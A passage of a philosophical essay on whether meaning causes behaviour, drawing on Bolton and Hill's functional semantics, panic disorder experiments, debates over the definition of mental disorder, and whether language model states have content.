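Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that nobody can change what the woman believes while leaving her brain as it was. Any intervention on the meaning therefore also changes something else that could have moved her arm, which the definition forbids. Woodward replied that this restriction makes sense for things that can vary separately, such as a drug and the kindness of the nurse who hands it out, but not where one thing depends on the other by its nature. For example, nobody could turn a scarlet triangle green and keep it scarlet. Woodward's reply seems right as an account of how scientists test causes. But Kim's argument concerns the very cases for which Woodward relaxes the rule, so the reply will not convince someone who already thinks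 that the neural firing alone moves her arm.

Functional semantics adds a difficulty of its own, because it defines meaning by the behaviour that meaning is supposed to explain. On Bolton and Hill's definition, a state means that the soup is poisoned because, other things being equal, it makes a person do what would be appropriate if the soup were poisoned. So it is no surprise that changing the meaning changes the behaviour. Explaining the behaviour by the meaning may then look as empty as saying that a pill makes people sleep because it has the power to bring on sleep.

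Bolton and Hill can answer this because the definition connects a belief with a range of behaviour, not just with what she does with one bowl of soup. A doctor who infers the belief from the tins can predict what she will do with the windows, and he could be wrong. Someone could also change the belief without acting on the behaviour directly, for example by getting her sister to eat a spoonful of the soup in front of her. If she then finished the bowl, drank from the tap and opened a window, we would have learned something about her that doesn't follow from the definition of "belief".

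Interventionism counts many kinds of thing as causes, which is both an attraction and a problem. John Campbell has applied it to psychiatry without using levels of explanation or requiring that mental causes make rational sense. A dose of amphetamine and a good argument could then each cause a belief, in the same sense of "cause". Thornton, in *Psychiatric Explanation and Understanding*, replies that psychiatrists still need understanding, because without rationality it is mysterious why the states they study should count as mental. Bolton and Hill need something similar, because an intervention can show that a belief makes a difference, but a norm is needed to distinguish someone who changed her mind for a good reason from someone who changed it only because of a drug.

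### History and context as causes

Dretske answers the problem by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but the electrician who wired the button to the bell explains why pressing it causes ringing rather than turning on a light. Similarly, when a man crosses the road to avoid a dog, the sight of the dog triggers a state in his brain, and the state makes him cross through its physical properties. But that state came to control his legs because, when he was six, it occurred in the presence of a dog that bit him. The fact that the state indicated a dog then helps explain why it makes him cross the road now.

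The same point applies beyond dog bites, because people learn many of their rules from other people, and that learning changes the brain. The meaning of events in a person's life can therefore explain why her neurons are connected as they are. This idea is attractive, but it gives the causal role to what the state indicated in the past, and it is less clear that it gives any role to what the state means now. Kim could also apply his argument to the learning, which was itself a series of physical changes.

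Potter and Mitchell (2025) criticise neuroscientists for treating the search for the causes of behaviour as a search for neural mechanisms. They distinguish several reductions in this habit, including from cognitive processes to neural mechanisms and from the whole brain to isolated parts. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes one of their examples, in which the orbitofrontal cortex receives identical signals from the auditory cortex but responds differently depending on the animal's history and current state. Potter and Mitchell regard this as causation by the signal's meaning.

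The example is a strong objection to explaining behaviour by one signal or one region alone, but a weaker objection to the exclusion argument, which is about the whole brain. The animal's history must have left traces in its orbitofrontal cortex to affect the response, so the complete physical state was different on the two occasions.

### The 2021 symposium

Bolton and Gillett's 2019 book updates the biopsychosocial model, the physician George Engel's proposal that illness has psychological and social causes as well as biological ones. Amoretti and Lalumera (2021), in *Book Symposium on The Biopsychosocial Model of Health and Disease*, introduce four commentaries on the book and a reply by Bolton, all published in a philosophy journal that year.

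In the commentary that bears most directly on whether meaning is a cause, Hane Htut Maung argued that Bolton and Gillett make contentious claims about norms and meaning in biology that they don't need. If interventionism is correct, a trial showing that social isolation affects recovery already shows that isolation is a cause, and no theory of information in cells could add to that.

Bolton accepts interventionism but thinks it isn't enough. A statistician can put any measured quantity into an analysis and call it "psychological". The analysis estimates how much of the variation in health goes with that quantity, without explaining what a psychological factor is or how it works. Bolton says that, given centuries of suspicion about mental causes, people will be free to treat psychological factors as epiphenomena that hide the real causes in the brain or the genes. This concession means he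 doesn't expect experiments alone to answer the exclusion argument.

Maung also questioned whether norms separate biology from physics. He pointed out that one can describe bodies as aiming at thermal equilibrium, and that even Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration can lead to distinct predictions for certain set-ups. Bolton answers that Newton's law still can't break down, whereas a gene codes for a protein under normal conditions and fails to produce it under abnormal ones. He argues that talk of aims adds nothing to the physical explanation of equilibrium, but that in biology it picks out what physically different processes have in common and helps people diagnose and repair faults.

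The second answer is better than the first. Many generalisations outside biology have exceptions. Dark clouds usually bring rain, but a dark cloud that passes without raining has not made an error. So exceptions to a regularity don't show that it involves a norm. Bolton's real reason for finding norms in biology is that organisms can live or die, and he insists that this difference existed long before anyone took an interest in it.

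Awais Aftab and Kristopher Nielsen preferred an enactivist account of mental disorder that does not use information-processing. They also endorsed the view that biologists need only Shannon information, which measures how much a signal reduces a receiver's uncertainty, not what the signal means. Bolton replies that even Shannon's theory involves a transmitter, a receiver and the possibility of error, none of which appears in the physics of energy. He adds that enactivists already find norms in all living things, and asks why they should then object to norms in biological information. That is a fair question, but an error in Shannon's sense is only a mismatch between what went in and what came out, so a telephone line can transmit a lie without error.

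Diane O'Leary objected that the biopsychosocial model is inconsistent about dualism. In reply, Bolton says that in the older biomedical model, mind and body are distinct but all causation happens at the physical level. These two claims are consistent, and together they are nearly the conclusion of the exclusion argument. Bolton instead puts biological, psychological and social events "in the same ontological space", so that they can affect one another.

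This is why Bolton and Gillett reject a popular way of reconciling the sciences. Fodor wrote that "The world, it seems, runs in parallel, at many levels of description", which suggests that physics and psychology could each give a complete explanation without conflicting. Bolton and Gillett object that in medical research, biological and psychological factors each account for part of the variation in an outcome, and the shares differ from one illness to another. It would make no sense to report that each accounts for all of it.

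The objection is a good one against parallel explanations of why some patients recover and others don't, but it does not answer Kim's exclusion argument. When a study attributes part of the variation to genes and part to loneliness, loneliness is competing with genes. In Kim's argument, loneliness competes with the lonely patient's complete physical state, which no study measures and which would include whatever effects loneliness had had on her brain.

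Maung thought the more useful question was how to choose among the many causes of any event. A patient's heart attack may depend on her arteries, her job, her father's genes and the oxygen in the air, but nobody would list the oxygen as a cause. Bolton says that he and Gillett reach much the same view by a different argument. Healthcare aims to make a difference, so it looks for a cause that has a large enough effect and that somebody can change. By that standard, what a symptom means to a patient is often a good candidate, because a conversation can change it.

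### Panic and the meaning of a heartbeat

Bolton cites studies suggesting that about three quarters of the patients doctors send to rapid-access cardiology clinics have symptoms that don't come from the heart. Some of these patients have panic disorder, which causes sudden attacks of intense fear. The psychologist David Clark proposed in 1986 that these attacks come from misreading bodily sensations. For example, a man notices his heart beating fast after climbing the stairs and takes it as the start of a heart attack. His fear makes his heart beat even faster, which seems to confirm what he thought. In Bolton and Hill's terms, he reads a harmless signal as a sign of danger.

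If Clark is right, changing what a sensation means without changing the sensation itself should be able to produce or prevent panic. Anke Ehlers and colleagues tried this in 1988 with 25 patients and 25 healthy volunteers. They played each person what seemed to be the sound of their own heart, then made the sound speed up abruptly, although the person's heart had not. Patients who believed the feedback became more anxious, and their real heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose. The healthy volunteers and the patients who doubted that the sound was accurate showed no comparable reaction.

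Everyone heard much the same sound, so the sound alone can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is what the sound meant to the listener. But the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would believe the feedback, and the patients who believed it may already have been more anxious than those who didn't.

In another experiment from 1988, Clark and colleagues asked people to read pairs of words aloud. The important pairs joined a bodily sensation to a disaster, such as "palpitations" and "dying", or "breathlessness" and "suffocate". Ten of the twelve patients with panic disorder had a panic attack while reading them. None of the healthy volunteers did, nor did any patients who had recovered after treatment. The recovered patients are the most interesting group because they had once been prone to panic. The groups were small, though, and a patient who guesses that a psychologist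 expects him to panic may be more likely to report that he did.

William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow came closer to changing only the meaning. In 1989 they had twenty patients with panic disorder breathe air containing 5.5 per cent carbon dioxide for fifteen minutes, which makes people breathless and often causes panic in patients like these. They told all the patients that they could reduce the gas by turning a dial whenever a light was on. The light came on for only ten of them, and the dial actually did nothing. Eight of the ten patients without the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten with it. If the light had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

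Both groups breathed the same gas. The light was a trivial physical difference, and it mattered only because of what the experimenters had told the patients about it. For an interventionist, this is a very direct, small-scale demonstration that the meaning of breathlessness helps to cause panic.

More recent work supports Clark's general account. In a 2018 review, Ohst and Tuschen-Caffier found that people with panic disorder interpret bodily sensations more catastrophically than healthy people or people with other anxiety disorders do. But most of that evidence comes from comparing groups, so it can't show by itself whether the interpretations or the panic came first.

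### Cognitive therapy

Bolton and Hill's *On the causal role of meaning* appeared in 1997 as a chapter in a book about how psychological therapies transform meaning. Cognitive therapists try to change meaning deliberately. They might ask a panic patient to breathe too fast for two minutes, notice that the dizziness he dreads soon appears, and consider whether fast breathing rather than a stroke has been causing it.

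In 1994, Clark and colleagues tested this approach in 64 patients, comparing cognitive therapy with relaxation training, the antidepressant imipramine and a waiting list. After three months, about 90 per cent of the patients in cognitive therapy were free of panic attacks, compared with about half of those in each of the other two treatments and 7 per cent of those on the waiting list. Patients who still misinterpreted their sensations at the end of treatment tended to do worse over the following year.

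In a 2010 study, Bethany Teachman and colleagues repeatedly measured symptoms and misinterpretations in 43 patients during twelve weeks of cognitive behaviour therapy to see which changed first. Drops in misinterpretation predicted later drops in panic severity. This fits the idea that the change in meaning causes the recovery, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control the misinterpretations separately from the rest of the therapy. Something else, such as growing confidence in the therapist, could have reduced the misinterpretations first and the panic a week later.

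Bolton credits an older trial of therapy for depression with doing a lot to change doctors' minds. Kathryn Tabb had suggested in the symposium that economic and professional interests sustain the biomedical model, so a philosophical argument is unlikely to dislodge it. Bolton replied that new findings can dislodge it, and mentioned Aaron Beck's decision to test cognitive therapy against medication. In the trial that Rush, Beck and colleagues published in 1977, 79 per cent of the patients in cognitive therapy improved markedly or recovered completely, compared with 23 per cent of those taking imipramine. The trial had only 41 patients, and later trials have usually found the two treatments about equally effective. Equal effectiveness would be enough for Bolton's argument, because on the view he opposes, only the drug should have worked by acting on a real cause.

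But someone who accepts the exclusion argument can still say that therapy works. When a therapist speaks, sound waves reach the patient's ears, her brain changes, and the changed brain produces less panic. The same goes for Sanderson's light. In each of these experiments, the patients whose sensations meant something different also had brains in a different physical state, so the results can't show which difference affected their panic.

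An experiment that gave two people the same brain state but different meanings could find that they moved differently only if the exclusion argument's second premise were false. Researchers could instead keep the meaning the same and vary its physical form. For instance, they could reassure patients with a light, a spoken sentence or a note in a second language, and test whether each prevented panic equally well. If so, the message matters and the form hardly does, as when the woman moves from state A to state B and still pushes the bowl away. Interventionists would count that as strong evidence that meaning is a cause. Kim would reply that some particular pattern of firing was still enough to calm the patient each time.

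## Whether mental disorder is a failure of function

Clark's theory of panic explains how a man can come to be terrified by his own heartbeat, but not what makes his condition a disorder. People often confuse these two questions, partly because "dysfunction" is a common answer to both. Functional semantics mainly helps to explain how conditions arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could define depression in terms of a person's reasons and still use processes in her brain to explain why she is depressed. A scientist who found the physical process behind a pattern of behaviour would not know from that whether the pattern was pathological, immoral or harmlessly odd.

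The definition matters because diagnoses help to determine who gets healthcare. DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, defines mental disorders as groups of symptoms that reflect an underlying dysfunction, and excludes behaviour that is merely deviant. But it defines most individual diagnoses by their symptoms alone, and psychiatrists seldom agree about what the underlying dysfunction is. *What is in a name?* (2025), a review of fifty years of definitions, divides them into those that require a dysfunction in the individual and those that require distress or disability. It also finds that authors use "dysfunction" in several senses, and that some use it to mean disability.

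### Harm and failed mechanisms

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and philosophy, proposed that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction". He defined dysfunction as "the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function" (quoted in Fagerberg 2022, *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*), where natural functions are those that come from natural selection. Wakefield thinks that whether a mechanism has failed is a matter of fact, but that social values determine what counts as harm to the person.

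A child who can't read because nobody taught him is worse off for it, but nothing in him has failed, so on this definition he has no disorder. The definition also explains why some past diagnoses were mistakes. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright described a disease called "drapetomania", which supposedly made slaves run away. He was wrong, because wanting to escape from slavery is not the failure of any mechanism. It would be harder to show this with a definition based on what a society finds abnormal.

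Natural selection favoured whatever helped people to leave descendants, whether or not it made them happy. Cosmides and Tooby (1999), in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, accept harmful dysfunction as a useful concept but point out that many dysfunctions are beneficial. For example, a man who had lost the capacity for sexual jealousy might be a better husband. A mechanism can also make someone miserable by working exactly as it evolved to. Cosmides and Tooby therefore separate the conditions that people have reason to treat from those in which a mechanism has failed.

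Wakefield's definition is also hard to apply to a particular patient. In a 2012 exchange, *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances called it "the best possible abstract definition" but complained that it doesn't help anyone decide whether a proposed diagnosis belongs in the manual. Wakefield relies on what he calls dysfunction indicators, behaviour that suggests a mechanism has failed.

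David Papineau reached a similar definition while arguing against "anti-psychiatrists" such as Thomas Szasz, who held that a condition with no physical basis is not a real illness. In *Mental Disorder, Illness and Biological Disfunction* (1995), Papineau says they are probably right that most mental disorders involve no physical disorder, but wrong to conclude that these are not illnesses. Mental mechanisms also have biological purposes and can fail to achieve them. On his view, such a failure is an illness if it incapacitates the person in some way.

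Papineau holds that functions can come from "individual learning" as well as from evolution. That would suit Bolton and Hill, who trace many symptoms to learned rules, but Fagerberg describes two awkward consequences. A woman who gives up a lifetime of bad habits no longer does something that learning had selected, yet she isn't ill. And in 1920 John Watson and Rosalie Rayner taught a baby, known as Little Albert, to fear a white rat by making a loud noise when he touched it. His fear came from normal learning and may have been doing what learning selected it to do, but it looks like a phobia.

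### What people bring to the clinic

Bolton told Sanati (2021), in *Derek Bolton*, that his main task in *What Is Mental Disorder?* was to examine Wakefield's assumptions, and that he was "unable to make it work". One of his reasons is that evolutionary dysfunction is a hypothesis that, in a passage Aftab quotes, he calls "uncertain, speculative, provisional" for most psychiatric conditions and probably false for some. To know whether depression is a dysfunction, for example, we would need to know what low mood evolved to do, if anything.

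Bolton's other reason is that nobody can separate purely natural functions from purely social ones, because upbringing and culture shape most or all of our evolved capacities. This would apply even if we had a complete record of human evolution. A seven-year-old who can't sit through a lesson may have a weak capacity for self-control, which presumably evolved, but he is also failing to meet a demand that schools invented. It is hard to see how anyone could work out which part of his difficulty is natural.

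Bolton also thinks that clinicians can diagnose and treat people using what Wakefield calls dysfunction indicators, without knowing whether these really indicate an evolutionary dysfunction. In his view, the answer makes no difference to the patient or to research. Bolton has had a stammer since childhood. He told Aftab that he never thought of himself as sick, but had no doubt that something was wrong with his capacity to speak when he wanted to. He didn't need a theory of how speech evolved to reach that conclusion or to look for therapy.

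Bolton, then, is concerned with distress and impairment that people can't manage without expert help. He concluded that there is "no stable reality or concept of mental disorder", only many different kinds of problem, though he had no doubt that the distress and disability are real. When Aftab asked how anyone could decide whether internet gaming disorder belongs in the manual, Bolton said that it must first be a well-defined pattern that different researchers can reliably find. People with a stake in the decision then have to weigh the distress and impairment it involves, and the harms and benefits of listing it. He thought science had little to contribute at that stage, but added that if researchers understood the mechanisms of drug addiction well, they could ask whether the same ones were at work in people who can't stop gaming.

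Bolton's approach is less convincing when the patient doesn't think she needs help. The woman who believes her neighbours are poisoning her might never go to a clinic. Bolton told Sanati that sometimes the family and wider society, rather than the patient, are distressed. But slave owners were also distressed when their slaves ran away. Bolton can reply that the slaves were not impaired. He also holds that human rights protections, rather than a definition of disorder, should govern what may be done to people for public safety. Those protections might have kept a doctor like Cartwright from treating anyone by force, but they would not show, as Wakefield's definition does, that his diagnosis was a medical mistake.

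### Disorder as a kind of experience

Eavy rejects natural functions as a source of standards, so he can't define disorder as their failure. He argues instead that illness, whether mental or physical, is a condition of human experience and value. Doctors may later discover a disease that causes the experience, but the patient is ill because of what she is going through. Eavy doesn't deny that psychiatric drugs work or that brain events help to cause disorders, but he thinks a disorder is more than those events.

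Many bad experiences are not mental disorders, and Eavy suggests that a "radical" kind of irrationality distinguishes those that are. Most irrational behaviour still makes some sense. A man who lights a cigarette after deciding to stop has given in to a craving, and a mother who won't believe her son is a thief has an obvious motive. Irrationality is radical when explanations of this sort fail, as they seem to when a patient says he is dead.

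This is close to Jaspers's view that delusions are beyond understanding, and it has a similar drawback. A man's fear of dogs makes sense once we know that one bit him as a boy. Eavy's suggestion would then seem to imply that the fear isn't a disorder, although the explanation makes him no less frightened. Whether someone is ill shouldn't depend on how well other people understand him. Eavy offers the idea tentatively, and it may work better for some delusions than for anxiety.

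### Fear on a dangerous street

Suppose a man lives on a street where somebody gets shot every few weeks. He sleeps badly and keeps away from his windows. He has given up an evening job because it meant waiting at the bus stop after dark. His fear is about as strong as the risk warrants, and his anxiety system is doing what it evolved to do, but he is miserable and short of money.

Wakefield would say that the man has been harmed but has no disorder, since no mechanism has failed. Papineau would agree, because on his view incapacity without dysfunction isn't illness. The man has no disorder by Eavy's standard either, because anyone can understand why he is afraid. Bolton and Hill's theory implies that his fear correctly represents the street as dangerous and guides his actions accordingly. They might add that constant fear could eventually harm him even though nothing was broken at first.

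On Bolton's later view, by contrast, the man has a good reason to seek healthcare if he can't manage his distress and sees it as a health problem, whatever his anxiety evolved to do. Wakefield's verdict has the advantage of directing attention to the shootings rather than to a supposed fault in the man, but it could leave him without help if treatment depends on a diagnosis. Cosmides and Tooby's distinction avoids this problem, since a doctor could help him sleep without deciding that anything in him had failed.

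Now suppose that he moves to a quiet town and is just as frightened two years later. This looks much more like an anxiety disorder, but it is not clear that any mechanism has failed. In *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, Garson considers whether there can be mental disorders without an inner dysfunction. In developmental plasticity, an organism's early surroundings affect how it grows. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet if they develop in water containing chemical traces of predators. If the predators then disappear, the helmet wastes energy, but the flea has developed just as it evolved to. Human anxiety may work similarly. If so, and if the man grew up on the dangerous street, his alarm may have become very sensitive as an evolved response to a dangerous childhood.

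Wakefield could reply that the alarm also evolved to readjust when life becomes safer, and has failed to do so. That might be true, but to show it he would need evidence about human evolution that nobody has. Or he could say that the man has no disorder, which few clinicians would accept. This case therefore counts against making evolutionary dysfunction a requirement for disorder.

Bolton's later view easily accounts for the man's case after he moves to the quiet town, because his distress is still unmanageable. But it classifies his condition the same way in both places, although he needs different help in each. In the quiet town, a therapist could encourage him to wait at a bus stop after dark and see that nothing happens, but on his old street he might get shot doing the same. Functional semantics explains the difference, because his fear was accurate on the old street and is mistaken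 in the quiet town. A clinician can use that fact without first deciding whether to call the fear a disorder.

### How far Bolton moved

In 1996 Bolton and Hill relied on evolution to explain what anxiety is for, so Eavy classes their theory with Wakefield's and Papineau's as "evolutionary-theoretic". Twelve years later, in *What Is Mental Disorder?*, Bolton argued that evolutionary dysfunction can't define mental disorder. The change is real but not a complete reversal, because the earlier book was mainly about how disorders arise. In the later one, Bolton took the conditions listed in the diagnostic manuals for granted and asked what general idea of disorder emerged from them, a description he accepted when Aftab put it to him. He said he had followed the approach of Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the DSM's third edition.

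Bolton also kept functions. In his 2019 book with Gillett, they are central to explaining how biological and psychological causes work. But he gave up the hope that evolved functions could distinguish disorder from ordinary trouble.

Still, his later argument weakens part of the earlier theory, though it doesn't refute it. Insofar as a state's meaning depends on what its mechanism evolved to do, the meaning is as speculative as the function. This hardly matters for fear, since nobody seriously doubts that fear helped our ancestors to avoid danger. It matters more for low mood, because if we don't know what low mood evolved to do, we can't use evolution to work out what a depressed person's despair represents. To explain such states, Bolton and Hill would have to rely more on what the person has learned and what she wants.

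Bolton described a related difficulty to Aftab in 2019. A simple diagram of the heart and blood vessels shows what the whole system does and what each part contributes. This gives doctors an outline of how the system can fail, and so a basis for classifying heart disease. Bolton admitted that he struggled with the contrast between the heart and psychological functions such as attention, for which he couldn't produce a similar outline. Attention serves purposes outside the body, and these vary greatly from one task to another. A proofreader needs to stay focused on the page, while a lifeguard needs to shift attention to any unusual splash. So one apparently can't tell from the brain's circuits alone whether attention is working well enough.

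The contrast is partly a matter of degree, because a good heart rate also depends on what a person is doing. But muscles need oxygen in much the same way in everyone, whereas people keep inventing new things to pay attention to. Functional semantics should also lead us to expect the difficulty, because it implies that judging whether mental states are working well requires looking at the environment.

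### Can a mind malfunction in a healthy brain?

Wakefield and Papineau both think a mental disorder can occur without a brain disorder, and both support this with a comparison to computers. Papineau imagines two people using the same word processor, one on a PC and one on a Macintosh. A bug in the program deletes text whenever either person tries to double-space it. Both machines are working as their makers intended, and the fault is in the software. Similarly, a person's mind could perhaps malfunction while her brain worked perfectly. Wakefield used the comparison in 2014 to criticise the Research Domain Criteria, a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health that treats mental disorders as disorders of brain circuits.

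Fagerberg argues that the comparison fails. On her analysis, an item is dysfunctional if it fails to do something that is one of its functions. The computer fails to double-space, but double-spacing is a function of the software, which other people designed separately from the hardware. The hardware's designers may never have thought about word processing. Nobody designed the mind separately from the brain. Fear spread because brains that produced it helped their owners survive, so producing fear is a function of the brain. Learning doesn't separate the mind from the brain either, because it works by changing connections between neurons. A mental mechanism that fails to do what evolution or learning selected it for is therefore a part of the brain that fails to perform its function.

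Some philosophers object that fear might involve different neurons in different people. Fagerberg answers that this is irrelevant. Corkscrews come in many designs too, but a winged corkscrew that can't open bottles is broken no matter how the others work.

Her argument defeats the comparison with software, but Wakefield has another example. Newly hatched goslings become attached to the first moving thing they see, which is usually their mother. Wakefield imagines a gosling that sees a fox first, follows it and gets eaten. The gosling's neurons stored an image just as they should have. He says the error was that the image was of a fox, and that one can't describe this error in terms of the brain's anatomy or physiology alone.

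This gosling probably has no dysfunction. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, compares it with a person who can't breathe in space without a spacesuit. Her lungs are fine, but they can't do their job there. Wakefield answers that imprinting on the wrong animal irreversibly disrupts the gosling's later development. That might give the gosling a dysfunction later on, but it doesn't show that the imprinting mechanism malfunctioned when the fox walked past. Fagerberg's two conditions also seem to imply that healthy lungs in a vacuum are dysfunctional. To avoid this, she needs to add that a part must fail in the conditions it evolved to work in, and then the gosling's brain has no dysfunction either. Bolton and Hill can say that the gosling, like the deer that runs from reeds, has made a mistake although none of its parts is faulty.

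Jurjako thinks the more important issue is how Wakefield defines a brain disorder. Wakefield requires that the failed function can be described entirely in terms of anatomy and physiology, without mentioning what any state is about. Jurjako thinks the most promising reason to accept this requirement is autonomism, the view that only whole persons have beliefs and reasons, and that scientists should explain parts of persons, such as brains, purely by causes and mechanisms.

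Jurjako objects that this doesn't fit how neuroscientists work. Many describe the brain as predicting sensory input and correcting its predictions when they are wrong. Some explain delusions as predictions so strong that incoming signals don't correct them. Autonomism also makes it hard to distinguish a brain process such as prediction from a non-cognitive one such as skin absorbing water. If brain processes can be about things, then a brain can fail in ways we can describe only by saying what its states are about. Jurjako concludes that autonomism gives no good reason to deny that mental dysfunctions are brain dysfunctions.

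Hutto and Myin would reply that the success of these models doesn't show that the brain literally has content. But Bolton and Hill should agree with Jurjako, because they already hold, in their encoding thesis, that brain states carry the meanings that guide action. They can accept that every mental dysfunction is a brain dysfunction and still maintain that a pathologist might find nothing unusual in the tissue.

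The philosopher Anneli Jefferson reaches a similar position on whether mental disorders are brain disorders. She wrote in 2020 that the relevant brain differences "derive their status as disordered from the fact that they realize mental dysfunction" (quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins, *When are we justified in calling mental disorders "brain disorders"?*). Researchers therefore have to identify the mental dysfunction before they can call a brain difference a disorder. They also have to find such a difference, rather than assume there must be one.

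Jefferson adds that the brain difference must be sufficient for the mental dysfunction, so that anyone with the brain difference has the dysfunction. Awais Aftab, in Psychiatry at the Margins, doubts that any typical mental disorder could meet this requirement, because what a brain region does depends so much on what the rest of the brain is doing. He would accept brain differences that are substantial, systematic and reliably associated with the dysfunction. Functional semantics gives another reason to prefer his weaker requirement, since the same brain state can represent danger accurately on one street and inaccurately on another.

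## Whether AI systems have functions that give their states content

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no biological ancestors or bodily needs. If its internal states have functions, those functions must come from something other than natural selection. Philosophers have discussed this mostly in terms of teleosemantics, by asking what a model's training selected its internal states to do. Bolton and Hill preferred a test based on behaviour and wrote long before such systems existed, so any application of their account to AI is an inference from their definitions.

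Whether an AI system's states have content is a separate question from whether the system is conscious. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 post on The Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can have states that represent things without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. For example, the mercury in a thermometer can misrepresent the temperature, but nobody thinks a thermometer is conscious.

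### How developers train a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it the start of a passage, such as "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's numerical settings, or weights, to make the actual next word, "way", more probable. After this pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, for instance by rewarding a model when a program it wrote passes its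 tests.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up any string of characters and find more characters, but she would never discover that one of them is about horses. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models process vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than symbols. Vectors are less arbitrary than symbols because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. But the vectors still come only from text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in their 2023 preprint *The Vector Grounding Problem* how they could be about anything other than text.

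Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry in 2020 with a story that Williams retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Two English speakers on separate islands send each other telegraph messages. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the speakers. It can send a sensible reply to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word with a coconut.

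The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can meet the first condition through what people write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model would be connected to it in the same way, through what people have written. Williams sees a significant hurdle here, because people so often write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that a model differs substantially from a human reader, because a model trained on text learns everything from others, while people learn only some things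 that way.

They rely mainly on fine-tuning for the second condition. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it achieves by predicting tokens. If developers reward true answers, the states that help produce them persist partly because of how the world is. A model fine-tuned this way fails at one of its ultimate functions when it gives a false answer. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. For example, someone might show a model a few colour names with their numerical codes, then ask for the code for navy blue. The answer would be right or wrong about a colour, even though the model doesn't retain what it learned from the examples.

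Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding pictures to the training data doesn't solve the problem. The image system CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and they see nothing in that training that would give it a function directed at the world. They argue that even a model that learned to predict lifelong recordings of everything people saw, heard and did would still only be predicting recordings. They contrast such systems with recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which some internal states persist because they help choose actions that succeed.

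Bolton and Hill should welcome this emphasis on action. But the contrast between CLIP and a fine-tuned chatbot is doubtful. People mostly wrote "dog" under a picture because there was a dog in it, much as raters mostly approve of an answer because it is true. If human judgement can connect a chatbot with the world, it is hard to see why it can't do the same for CLIP.

### What training selects

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection to confer functions. Weights that reduce errors persist, just as traits that help animals survive do. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction reduces error, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't matter because both processes establish a difference between normal and abnormal performance. The theory of selected functions supports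 their argument, since a state that survived training because it reduced errors is there because of what it did.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, objects that engineers also tune simple controllers until their states guide behaviour successfully, so a car's cruise control would have states with content too. Bolton and Hill can accept this conclusion, as they can for a thermostat, and it sounds less strange once one separates content from understanding.

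Functional accounts of content need goals as well as functions to say which behaviour is appropriate. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers an account of which systems have goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorted pictures into a thousand categories. In training it received the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the score, and each of its moves affected what it faced next. Butlin holds that AlexNet has a function but no goals, while DQN has goals because it learns to do things for the sake of what they make possible later.

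DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the system has learned to expect 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the door is still 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate rises, and the system comes to open the door because it leads to that room.

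Pre-training resembles AlexNet's training, since the model's predictions don't affect which passage it sees next. On Butlin's account, pre-training should give a language model functions but no goals. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is more like DQN's training, because the model must take early steps that are rewarded only later. Butlin was writing about classifiers and game players, but his distinction gives some reason to think that language models trained to complete tasks have goals that those trained only on text lack.

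### About the world or about words?

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. Someone then asks a chatbot for the capital of Poland, and it answers "Warsaw". The chatbot has failed if its task is to give the right answer, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people would most probably write next.

Williams uses Shea's theory to decide between these descriptions by asking which outcomes training stabilised. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations, even when they are false. This suggests that the states of a model that has only been pre-trained represent patterns among words. Williams argues that human feedback supports a different description of the task, because raters choose between answers partly by what the answers mean.

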